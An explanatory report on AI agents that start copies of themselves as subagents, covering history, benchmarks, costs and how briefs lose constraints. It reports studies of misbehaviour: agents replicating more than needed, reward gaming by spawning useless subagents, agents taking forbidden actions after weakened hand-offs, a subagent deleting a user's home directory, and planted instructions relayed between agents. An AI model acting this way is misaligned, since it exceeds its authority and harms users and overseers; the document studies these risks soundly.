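# AI agents that delegate to copies of themselves: capability, failure and oversight

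## What it means for an agent to delegate to copies of itself

An AI agent self-delegates when it starts more copies of the model it runs on, gives each one part of its work and uses the results. In 2026, people encounter this mostly in AI coding tools, some of which delegate without being asked. Anyone who sets up or supervises such a tool has to manage a group of agents that all had the same training and mostly cannot see each other's work.

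### Models, instances and agents

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are fixed by training. A computer loads the weights and feeds them text, and the model returns more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Each such computation is a running instance of the model. The text available to an instance is its context: instructions, messages, tool results and its own earlier output. Any details specific to the task must be in the context, because the weights contain only what the model learned in training. Space in the context is limited, and according to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, quality tends to drop as marginal detail accumulates, a decline that developers call context rot.

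An agent is an instance that works in a loop with tools. The program around it carries out the model's requests (read this file, run that command), puts the results into the context and lets the model continue until it finishes the task. A copy is another running instance of the same weights, with its own context. The provider's servers already hold the weights, so starting a copy duplicates nothing on disk and only gives the servers one more stream of text to process.

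An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, instructs other agents and combines their results. The instructions it writes are called the brief. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts for part of a task, and it is a copy only if it runs on the same weights as its parent. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* defines a subagent as "an isolated Claude instance with its own context window", which covers both copies and other Claude models. Subagents may start subagents of their own. A delegation tree is the full set of these agents, including the orchestrator, with a record of which agent started which.

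Suppose a company asks an agent to audit 20 software modules for security flaws, list the flaws by severity, and change nothing. The agent could read the modules one after another in a single context, which would already contain the source code of eleven modules when it reached the twelfth. Or it could act as an orchestrator and start 20 copies of itself, one per module.

### Origins and spread

The idea of an agent delegating to copies of itself predates any system that could do it. In a post from January 2016, republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a man named Hugh with a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for the post's title. Christiano offered it as a precise way to specify a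 person's "enlightened judgment", and readers asked how the recursion could end. A commenter, Vaniver, replied with the example of a mathematical conjecture. Hugh asks for three lemmas that would settle it, and the copy that receives the first lemma asks for smaller ones. Any copy that can answer directly does so, but no work gets done if every copy merely passes the question along.

Christiano guessed that ten levels of copies of a person named Hugh, each with a day to think and ten questions to ask, might get from knowing no calculus to general relativity. Another commenter, cousin_it, objected that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. They disagreed about whether many short periods of thought, connected only by messages, can replace one long one. The same doubt applies to today's agents when they split work among copies of themselves.

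*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a training method called iterated amplification. A human overseer splits a question into subquestions, has several copies of the current model answer them and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the improved model supplies the copies for the next round. The experiments covered five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. The paper acknowledges that these experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The copies in this method only produce training data, and the finished model answers alone, whereas an agent in 2026 delegates while it works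 and the model itself decides how to split the task.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023) describes an early trial of delegation at run time. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside group with early access to GPT-4, placed the model in a simple loop that let it execute code, reason in writing and "delegate to copies of itself". ARC tested whether this program, running on a cloud service with a little money and an account with a language model provider, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. The early versions were ineffective. This result was preliminary because ARC did no fine-tuning and did not have the final model.

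Three years later, the loop had become a product feature. In *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, Willison (2026) reported on 16 March that OpenAI had made subagents generally available in Codex, its coding agent. He described the pattern as "widely supported in coding agents now" and listed documentation for tools including Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Visual Studio Code and Cursor.

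The decision to delegate has begun to move from the user to the model. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's *Subagents* page, Codex started subagents only when explicitly asked. According to OpenAI's later documentation, most settings require either an explicit request or project instructions that call for delegation, but at the "Ultra" setting ChatGPT may delegate unasked. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than its earlier models. When Claude Opus 5 runs under Claude Code's standard instructions, Anthropic adds a line telling it not to start subagents unless someone asks.

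### One delegation, step by step

An orchestrator starts a copy of itself with an ordinary tool call. In the message logs in *How Agents Manage Other Agents* (2026), the call includes a written task ("Review PR #42 for security issues. Focus on auth changes."), the kind of agent and the tools it may use. The new agent usually runs on the same model as its parent. This is the default in Claude Code, Codex and Hermes Agent, an open system from Nous Research, so users who don't change the setting will mostly get copies. One exception is Anthropic's built-in search subagent, which runs on Opus for subscribers whose main conversation runs on Claude Fable.

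The brief is the only thing that passes from parent to child, apart from material that the software loads automatically. Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation* makes this point under the heading "Subagents Know Nothing" and compares a bad brief with a good one. The bad brief reads "Fix the error", which leaves the copy to guess which error. The good one names the file and line, quotes the error message, explains that one function returns nothing when a certain header is missing, and gives the project's location and Python version. The parent already had all of this in its context, but it had to recognise that the copy would not.

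The copy then starts with its own context. In Claude Code, this contains a system prompt, the brief, the project's standing instruction files and usually a snapshot of the code's version history. It does not include the parent's earlier conversation, the files the parent has read or the notes the parent keeps between sessions. The copy gets most of the parent's tools. Neither Claude Code nor Hermes lets an ordinary subagent ask the user a question, and Hermes also withholds the tools for writing to shared memory, messaging other platforms and scheduling further work. An owner can restrict the tools further, for instance to reading and searching only, which would suit the audit.

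The copy for module 14 now reads its files and runs its checks, but only its final report enters the orchestrator's context. In a walkthrough by Anthropic that OCDevel cites, a research subagent read about 6,100 tokens of files and returned 420 tokens. The orchestrator may wait for the report and receive it as the direct result of the call, or it may receive a notification some turns later.

In the last step, the merge, the orchestrator writes one answer from the 20 reports in its context. It may summarise the reports again as it does so, in which case a flaw in module 14 passes through two summaries before a person reads about it. Anthropic advises anyone who wants a subagent's exact words to ask for them in the prompt.

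A fork is a subagent that inherits the whole conversation so far, so it needs little briefing. Claude Code by default allows the model to start forks on its own, and Codex may do something similar. In the OpenAI forum thread *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, one user found that 360 subagents launched from a long conversation used 2.6 times as much of the account's allowance as 352 launched from a new one, and another user traced this to a default that passes on the parent's history. A fork loses far less context than a subagent that relies on a briefing, but it also inherits the parent's earlier mistakes.

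### What copies share, and what follows

Copies have the same weights, so they share everything training produced: knowledge, skills, habits of reasoning and blind spots. They do not share context or memory, and their permissions may differ. Two copies with the same brief can also write quite different reports, because a model usually picks each token partly at random from the likely candidates. Readers can easily mistake this variety for independent judgement, even though both reports come from the same weights.

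This arrangement differs from a lone agent or a human team in four ways. The copies' errors are correlated, information is lost at each hand-off, the number of copies grows with computing power, and the agents pass authority to one another as text.

For the correlation there is a direct measurement. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 estimation questions. Each team in their main experiment consisted of 2 to 30 copies of one model with the same prompt. They wrote the error of a single answer as

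e = μ + c + u

where μ is the model's overall bias, c its characteristic deviation on that question and u the chance deviation of one answer. Averaging over copies shrinks u and leaves μ and c exactly as they were. In the median model c accounted for a share ρ = 0.906 of the variance in errors. The number of independent answers that N copies are worth is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), which for 30 copies comes to about 1.1. Teams of thirty accordingly reduced a single agent's error by a median of 1.7 percent, where answers without a shared error on each question would have reduced it by 74 to 79 percent.

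These models were small, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and estimating a quantity differs from auditing code, so the 0.906 can't be assumed to hold for other work. Fortuna and Bertalanič also leave the cause open: similar training text, the questions themselves and mistakes in the answer key could all contribute. The same arithmetic still applies to other work, however. If a model habitually misses one kind of flaw in how login sessions expire, 20 copies will tend to miss it in 20 modules, and another copy that checks their work will tend to pass it. Nous Research found that in benchmark runs where Hermes answers once and exits, most of the subagents it started were asked for this kind of check, an independent review of Hermes's own work.

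Information can be lost both when the orchestrator briefs a copy and when the copy reports back. The person may have mentioned an hour ago that the passwords in module 7 are dummies. If the orchestrator leaves this out of the brief, the copy will report a serious leak. A copy may also notice an odd pattern, judge it minor and leave it out of its summary. If four other copies do the same, no one can see that the pattern occurs in five modules. A lone agent loses information too, since Claude Code condenses a conversation that outgrows its context, but it would at least have read all five modules itself.

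A firm that wants 20 more auditors has to find and train them, while an agent can add 20 copies of itself with a few tool calls and the computing power to run them. By default, Claude Code allows 20 subagents at once and three layers of them below the main conversation, with no limit on the total over a session. A separate workflow feature coordinates dozens to hundreds. Hermes by default forbids subagents to delegate further because, as Nous Research explains, three levels with three children each would put 27 agents (3 × 3 × 3) at the bottom of the tree. More copies can finish work sooner if it can be split up, but they also multiply the cost and the amount a supervisor has to read, especially after something has gone wrong, as in the Hugging Face incident of 2026.

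Authority is the least familiar of the four. A human auditor can check a manager's instruction against a contract, a signature or a face, but a copy has only the text in its context and whatever limits the surrounding software enforces. In Claude Code, a subagent treats messages from the agent that launched it as ordinary task direction, but these messages cannot replace the user's approval of a restricted action. Reports travelling the other way have a header that identifies them as the subagent's words and includes the warning that they "carry no authority from you". Anthropic worries that a subagent may read a web page or file containing planted instructions and repeat them in its report. The labels matter because the position of a message can mislead. In one of the logs in *How Agents Manage Other Agents*, a background subagent's late result appears where the user's messages go, and only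 a tag shows that no person wrote it.

### Delegating to another model, sampling and self-replication

Many systems hand work to a different model. Nous Research recommends this to save money, with a strong model planning and cheap ones executing. Hand-offs, the number of agents and authority work much as they do among copies. Different models' errors are less alike than copies' errors, but the difference is smaller than one might hope. In the estimation study, answers from different models correlated at 0.591, so 30 of them were worth about 1.65 independent answers, and no mixture of models beat a team made up only of copies of the most accurate model.

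In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of different models judge the same true and false claims, and used a simple classifier to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Choosing the second model from another family lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and rose slightly with another type of classifier, because it also depends on how often each model errs. If one model wrongly accepts 10 percent of false claims and another accepts 5 percent, both will wrongly accept 0.5 percent if their errors are independent and 5 percent if their errors overlap completely.

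*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they share a developer or an architecture, or if both are accurate overall. Neither study paired a model with a copy of itself. Copies share everything that made those pairs similar, so results from mixed systems probably understate how often copies make the same mistakes. Those results are a better guide to what gets lost in a brief or a summary.

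Sampling several answers also uses many instances of one model, but they all get the same question, and their answers are averaged or put to a vote. The instances don't divide the work, and in the basic form none of them receives information about the others. The teams that Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged were of this kind. In the audit, each copy has its own module and tools and can act. Dividing the work this way removes even the modest protection of a vote, because if only one copy reads module 14, there is no second reading to correct a chance mistake.

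Self-delegation is different from self-replication, though both are described as making copies. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines self-replication as an agent transferring its model weights, application code and runtime environment to other machines without human supervision. Self-delegation moves no weights, because the copies are further requests to a service that someone else runs. In Hermes, stopping the session also stops the subagents working under it. ARC's GPT-4 test involved both delegation and replication. The model could delegate to copies of itself, and one of the abilities tested was setting up copies on a server.

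The experiments by Zhang and colleagues fall between the two. In one, an agent had to keep a busy online service responsive and could use a standard administrative command to add replicas of itself inside a cluster the researchers had provided. More than half of the 21 models in the study showed a marked tendency to replicate more than the situation required. In this task, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct made too many replicas in all ten trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in none, though both succeeded in replicating every time. No agent in the task had to secretly copy its weights elsewhere, and none of the replicas received a brief. The task measured restraint in using a permitted ability to replicate, which an orchestrator with 20 modules and no fixed limit on copies also needs.

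## Deciding whether to split a task among copies

Splitting a task among copies lets a system use more tokens on it, gives each part a fresh context and allows several searches to run at once. But the copies repeat some of each other's work and compress their findings into short messages, which the orchestrator then has to merge. Whether splitting is worthwhile depends mainly on how much each part of the task relies on the others.

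### Where the gain comes from

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a system for answering research questions in which an orchestrator, called the lead agent, delegates to subagents. On an internal test, the system scored 90.2 percent higher than a single agent running Claude Opus 4. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed, while the lead agent divided the work and found the answer. The lead agent ran Opus 4 and the subagents ran the weaker Sonnet 4, so the subagents were not copies of the lead agent.

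The system also used far more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. Anthropic thinks multi-agent systems work mainly because they use more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variance in scores. The 90.2 percent figure therefore combines the effect of dividing the work with the effect of using more tokens.

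A fresh context saves tokens as well as protecting quality. At every step a model processes everything already in its context, so a long run costs more than its length suggests. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, define the context cost of a run as the sum, over all its steps, of the material from earlier steps. If each of T steps adds c tokens, the cost is

c × T(T − 1) / 2

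and twenty separate runs of T/20 steps cost about a twentieth as much in total. The saving shrinks when a copy needs results from another copy, because it then carries them through all its remaining steps. The formula also ignores the compression that many agents apply to old context.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, take the idea of fresh contexts furthest. Their method stores the user's text as a variable in a Python session and puts only its length and a short extract in the model's context. The model writes code to inspect the rest, and that code can call a language model on any slice, inside a loop if necessary. Results stay in variables until the model needs them. Because a few lines of code can start a thousand calls, the model isn't limited to the modest number of briefs it could write out for an ordinary subagent tool.

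The experiments with Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, tested calls to copies, whereas the main experiments with GPT-5 used the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls. On questions about code repositories, Qwen3-Coder scored 20.0 when it received the text directly, 66.0 when it could explore the text through code but not call copies, and 56.0 when it could do both. On OOLONG, a test in which the answer depends on nearly every line of a long text, the corresponding scores were 36.0, 43.5 and 48.0. Much of the improvement came from keeping text out of the context, which does not require copies. Copies improved the score further on OOLONG, where the whole text needed close reading.

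Letting copies call further copies gave mixed results. With two levels of calls instead of one, Qwen3-Coder rose from 44.7 to 68.0 on questions that combine facts from several documents, but fell from 48.0 to 26.0 on OOLONG. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab attribute the drop to Qwen3-Coder's frequent syntax errors, which spread when the calls run their own code. GPT-5 calling GPT-5-mini made fewer such errors. Its score on the hardest test, which requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries, rose from 58.0 with one level to 76.0 with three. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the core experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, describes redundant calls, long delays and runaway token use.

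### What a split costs when the budget is fixed

An experiment has to give one agent and several agents the same compute budget to separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of using more compute. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Google, did this. The revised version covers 260 configurations of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six benchmarks, and five ways of organising the work. The five were a single agent, several agents working separately, several debating as equals, several working under an orchestrator, and several working under an orchestrator while also exchanging messages with one another. Each main configuration used one model throughout, so the teams consisted of copies.

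The design with an orchestrator is the closest to self-delegation. Averaged over models, it changed the single agent's score as follows.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −1.2% |
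| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% |

Across all the team designs, results ranged from the +80.8 percent in the table to −70.0 percent, for separate agents on PlanCraft, with a mean of −0.3 percent. At equal budgets, splitting a task made almost no difference on average, but it helped a lot in some cases and hurt a lot in others.

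The records of individual runs explain the two extremes. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, one agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the item. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting, which was the only necessary job of the three. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, which gave the orchestrator three different sets of findings to combine.

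Coordination also used up the token budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, while a team with an orchestrator took 27.7. Each trial had only about 4,800 reasoning tokens, so three agents would have had about 1,600 each. This limit makes coordination look worse than it would in a coding tool where each copy can use tens of thousands of tokens. The study is good evidence about whether splitting a task uses tokens efficiently, but weaker evidence about whether a team with plenty of tokens can do more than one agent whose context is full.

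Kim and colleagues also propose a threshold. Once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of a task, they found, extra agents tend to stop helping. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 percent. The reasoning is plausible, since a strong agent leaves less room for improvement while the costs of coordination stay the same. But the number itself is soft. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could lie well to either side of 45 percent. The 0.236 is only suggestive once the analysis corrects for the 19 coefficients it tested. Terminal-Bench also shows that a low success rate is no guarantee,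 because the single agent was well below the line and the orchestrator still made things worse.

The full model explained only about 37 percent of the variance in configurations it had not seen, or 41 percent with a different measure of the AI model's ability. A simpler version, using only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36 percent. The full model was better at ranking the options, and picked the best of the five designs in 87 percent of the held-out cases. It can therefore help someone choose a design for a familiar kind of task, but it can't predict how well that design will score.

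A smaller experiment mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the strong model. In all three model families, strong subagents mattered more than a strong orchestrator. Anthropic's 2025 setup, which used the stronger model as the orchestrator, saved money, but that model may have been more useful as a subagent.

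### Finding where a task comes apart

Yuan and colleagues looked for a more direct measure of whether a task will split well. They draw a finished run as a graph, with each step as a point. A line connects an earlier step to a later one if removing the earlier step from the agent's history would make the later action noticeably worse. Some lines are bridges, meaning that cutting one would split the graph into two pieces. A bridge marks a good place to divide the work, because everything the second piece needs from the first passes through that one connection.

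An agent in the middle of a task can't see the finished graph, so it has to guess where the bridges will be. Yuan and colleagues built a method called SAIGE that makes this guess after each step. If it finds a likely bridge, it starts a subagent for the work on the far side, and that subagent looks up earlier results only when it needs them. They compared SAIGE with a single agent and three existing multi-agent methods on four benchmarks. They ran every method first on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and then on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the agents in each run were copies of the same model.

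Splitting didn't help with programming. On Terminal Bench 2.1, the single DeepSeek agent scored 76.71, SAIGE 75.50 and the other methods between 67.47 and 71.49. On everyday office-style tasks from the AgentIF-OneDay benchmark, SAIGE raised the single agent's score from 53.57 to 71.80. The gain on research reports was smaller, from 51.49 to 55.23. Results with GPT-5.6 Luna followed the same pattern. The tasks that split well fall into several pieces, with a single connection between one piece and the next. The paper's abstract uses the phrase "sparse bridge-edge structures" for this, which is confusing because the paper's own analysis found more bridges in these tasks.

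With four agents on AgentIF-OneDay, letting subagents start their own subagents lowered the score from 71.80 to 66.39, and a third layer lowered it to 63.17, while input tokens rose from 185 million to 272 million. Allowing six agents in a single layer also lowered the score, to 64.02. These tests used only DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The tasks had an average of 2.82 bridges, which would divide them into three or four pieces, so the best number of agents was close to the number of pieces. A task with 20 separate pieces might well support 20 copies.

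A false bridge did more harm than a missed one. If the agent wrongly identifies a bridge, the subagent may wait for information that never arrives, whereas missing a bridge only means the agent does more of the work itself.

### Training a model to divide its own work

Most orchestrators divide work by following instructions in a prompt. Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, learned to divide work through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes two ways this training could fail. The orchestrator could do all the work itself even when it was able to delegate, which the paper calls serial collapse. It could also start many subagents without dividing the task usefully, just to collect the reward for parallel work.

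The reward had one part for each problem and a third for the result:

reward = λ₁ × (starting subagents) + λ₂ × (subagents finishing their subtasks) + (quality of the final answer)

During training, λ₁ and λ₂ shrank to zero, so by the end only the quality of the answer counted. The subagents were frozen earlier versions of the model, and at first smaller models, because it is hard to tell whether the orchestrator or a subagent was responsible for a result when both are changing. In the tests, the subagents ran on K2.5 itself.

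The training limited what the Kimi Team call critical steps, but set no equivalent limit on total work. At each stage, they count the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Suppose an orchestrator takes one step to start 20 copies, and 19 of them finish in 20 steps while the last needs 60. The stage counts as 61 critical steps, although the copies took 440 steps in total. Dividing the slow job equally among three copies would reduce the count to 21, whereas starting more copies for the other 19 jobs would not reduce it at all. The measure rewards speed, so a system can do well on it and still be expensive to run.

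On BrowseComp, K2.5 scored 60.6 as a single agent and 78.4 with subagents. But a single agent that discarded old context when it ran out of room scored 74.9, so about four-fifths of the gain was available without copies. On WideSearch, which asks for large collections of facts, subagents raised the score from 72.7 to 79.0 and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. The speedup is more convincing than the score gains, because none of the comparisons held total tokens equal and the second-largest gain, after BrowseComp, was on an in-house test designed to reward parallel work.

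Kimi K2.5's launch announcement gave a limit of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that its successor, K2.6, runs up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. These limits are a poor guide to speed. *SwarmBench* (2026), which compares models as orchestrators, found that K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer. Waiting and repeated work accounted for the difference.

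### Searches with dozens to thousands of agents

Searching for software vulnerabilities seems ideal for splitting, because one agent can find a flaw without help from the others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) compared two ways to organise such a search. In one, researchers started 45 agents with identical prompts, gave them a shared forum and let them choose where to look in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. In the other, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. All the agents in each search used the same model, so they were copies, but none had started another.

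With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent ones found 21. But the coordinated agents had a budget of 27 million tokens, compared with 6.5 million for the independent ones, and roughly half of the 266 were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Counting only the core directories, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability. Coordination helped mainly by letting agents move to more promising code, and it did not make them clearly better at searching the same code.

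The coordinated and independent methods had only 12 findings in common. For Claude Opus 4.8, the forum post *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* reports 41 coordinated findings, 14 independent ones and 3 in common. The agents in each comparison had the same weights, so the small overlap must come from differences in where they looked, what they had read and how long they searched. Copies share blind spots, but they still find different flaws when they are sent to look in different places.

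Much larger runs followed in September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest...* (2026). The same month, Anthropic said about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool.

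These runs show that developers can put thousands of agents on one problem, but they are much weaker evidence about self-delegation. OpenAI attributes the proof to an internal system and an internal model, but the number of agents doesn't show who started them, since a researcher's script can launch 10,000 instances as easily as an orchestrator can. People may also have guided much of the DNA search. "Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy" (CNN, October 2026) quotes the researcher Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who suspected more human guidance than Anthropic had suggested.

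The mathematical run had an advantage that an ordinary task may lack, because OpenAI published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With a check that reliable, thousands of failed attempts use tokens but don't mislead anyone. A security audit has no such check, so each extra report takes up someone's attention.

### A procedure for deciding

Models can't yet reliably judge when to delegate. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool for passing work to any of 11 different models. Without information about the other models, the agents used it between 0.02 and 0.41 times per task, depending on the benchmark. Gao and colleagues estimate that ideal delegation would have raised the agents' scores by 15 to 31 points. That estimate depends on sending each task to the model best at it. Delegating to copies can't produce this gain because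 they all have the same skills, so an agent working with copies only has to decide whether to split the task and where.

A person who knows the structure of a task can help a model considerably in dividing it. In one experiment, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab gave GPT-5.2 long reasoning problems made of connected parts. When the model chose how to divide the problems, its overall score rose from 38.7 to 50.6, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6. With hints on how to divide them, it scored 65.6 overall and 32.0 in mathematics.

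The evidence supports the following procedure:

1. Try one agent on a sample of the task. If it succeeds about half the time or more and the whole task fits in its context, expect little from copies. If a full context is the only problem, first try storing material in files or clearing out old results.
2. List the parts of the task and write down what each needs from the others. A part is separable if a brief written in advance can contain everything it needs and a short report can contain everything it produces.
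3. Keep parts together if they would have to exchange messages while they work or change the same files. If each part needs the result of the one before, a split provides fresh contexts but saves no time.
4. Start no more copies than there are separable parts, in a single layer. Divide an unusually long part if the others would have to wait for it.
5. Set a token budget that includes planning, merging and checking. Then ask whether one agent with the same budget would do as well, and test this on a sample if the task will recur.

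The second step matters most. In the Google study, the financial tasks and PlanCraft had nearly equal overall complexity scores (0.41 and 0.42), but an orchestrator raised performance by 80.8 percent on the financial tasks and cut it by half on PlanCraft.

### The 20-module audit

Results on programming benchmarks are mostly evidence against splitting, and Anthropic warned in 2025 that most coding tasks have fewer independent parts than research. The audit is different because its agents only read files, so no copy can break another's work by editing a shared one. A copy can also usually tell whether a module handles passwords safely by reading only that module. The audit requires close reading of every file, and copies helped Qwen3-Coder with that kind of work.

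Some flaws, however, arise from how modules interact. Module 3 may accept a request without checking the user's permissions because its programmer assumed that module 9 had already done so. Two copies that read one module each would probably both miss the problem, since each module looks reasonable alone. The first reading of the audit should therefore be split by module, and one additional copy should follow login and permission checks across the modules involved.

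For the budget, we assume that each module contains 30,000 tokens of code. A copy reads one module and 5,000 tokens of instructions, produces 10,000 tokens of notes and test results, and returns a 1,000-token report, for a total of 46,000 tokens. In the table, we count each piece of text once for every agent that reads or writes it.

| Part of the audit | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Planning and writing the briefs | 30,000 |
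| First reading by 20 copies, one per module | 920,000 |
| One copy following permission checks through four modules | 140,000 |
| Five copies searching again wherever they choose | 230,000 |
| Reading 26 reports and writing the final list | 36,000 |
| Reserve for failed or repeated work | 144,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 |

The reason for the five free searches is that, in the vulnerability experiment, agents that chose their own targets found different flaws from agents with fixed assignments. The copies doing these searches should see the first reports so they can look for the same kind of flaw elsewhere. Anyone who needs to save tokens could drop these searches first, since the 20 assigned copies will already have read everything once.

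One agent would need about 815,000 tokens to read the same modules and write the list, while an orchestrator and 20 copies would use 980,000, a fifth more, without the extra searches. But the single agent uses more once we count the text that a model processes again at each step. If each module takes 20 steps of 2,000 tokens, the single agent would reprocess about 160 million tokens over 400 steps, and the 20 copies would reprocess 7.6 million in total. Discounts for repeated text would narrow the difference in price, and so would compressing the context, which the single agent would have to do to finish the audit. However, compression is also a reason to split the task, because the agent might lose its notes on module 2 before it reached module 20.

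Before committing the full budget, the company could run one copy on two modules whose flaws it already knows. If the copy misses most of the flaws, 20 copies will probably repeat the failure across the codebase, so the company should first improve the instructions or choose another model. If the copy finds most of them, then despite the 45 percent threshold, the split is still worthwhile for this task because the modules together are too large for one context and the copies can read them at the same time.

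## Writing the brief so that the goal survives each hand-off

Once the company has decided to split the audit, the orchestrator has to write a brief for each copy. The shared weights help, because a copy will interpret an ambiguous phrase much as the orchestrator would. But the orchestrator may not notice that a brief omits details already in its own context, which the copy would then have to guess.

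Goal drift is a growing gap between what the person asked for and what the agents pursue. It can start when a brief leaves something out or adds something the person never said. It can also start when a copy treats its subtask as the whole goal, or continues a mistaken course from a record it inherited.

### What drops out of a brief

Hand-offs tend to lose the limits on a task before they lose its facts. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, wrote 36 workplace scenarios in which one agent summarises a conversation for the next, and tested one model at a time. Each conversation contained facts the next agent needed and limits on their use, such as an instruction to keep something out of the final report. A judge model scored each limit 1 if it survived intact, 0.75 if it was paraphrased, 0.35 if it was weakened and 0 if it was missing. The average score was about 0.80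 in free-form summaries and about 0.57 in summaries capped at 25 words, while the facts survived almost completely in both.

A restriction can also lose its force while remaining in the hand-off. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer notes that nobody may send a document outside the company until security approves it. The hand-off describes this approval as a formality, and the next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but asks to send the document anyway. When hand-offs deferred responsibility for the problem, 60.8 percent of runs ended in a forbidden action, compared with none when the hand-off carried the original restriction. The rate is high partly because the acting agent had instructions to trust the hand-off and not to let mere caveats stop it. The study varied the wording of the hand-off, not the pairing of models,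 so its result is about how to phrase a restriction for any receiving agent, whether or not it is a copy.

Ethical limits can disappear in the same way, when no single subtask looks harmful. The damage can also be as ordinary as deleted files. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which a user asked a Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to the agent's full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised, so a better brief alone might not have prevented it.

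Even with an accurate brief, a copy can drift if it loses sight of what its subtask is for. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that finds the actress it needs and then runs three more searches on the same film. It also describes an agent that verifies answers and keeps rejecting good ones because it puts its own standard of certainty above finishing the task. A copy whose only job is to find flaws in module 7 could similarly fill its report with trivial ones.

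### What the orchestrator adds: "Lost in Delegation"

The clearest evidence on briefs between copies comes from *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026). Its tasks were lists of simple, independent facts: the release years of five books, the ages of Nobel laureates, the economic growth of four countries or the launch years of four products. Half of the test sets covered facts from before the models' training data ended, and half covered more recent facts, which the models could find only by searching.

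The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B. Each model worked without search, as a single agent with search, and as an orchestrator that had no search but could brief copies of itself that did. With forced delegation, the orchestrator had to delegate every item, while with optional delegation it could answer from memory. The copies returned only their final answers. The table shows the average share of items answered correctly.

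| Set-up | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

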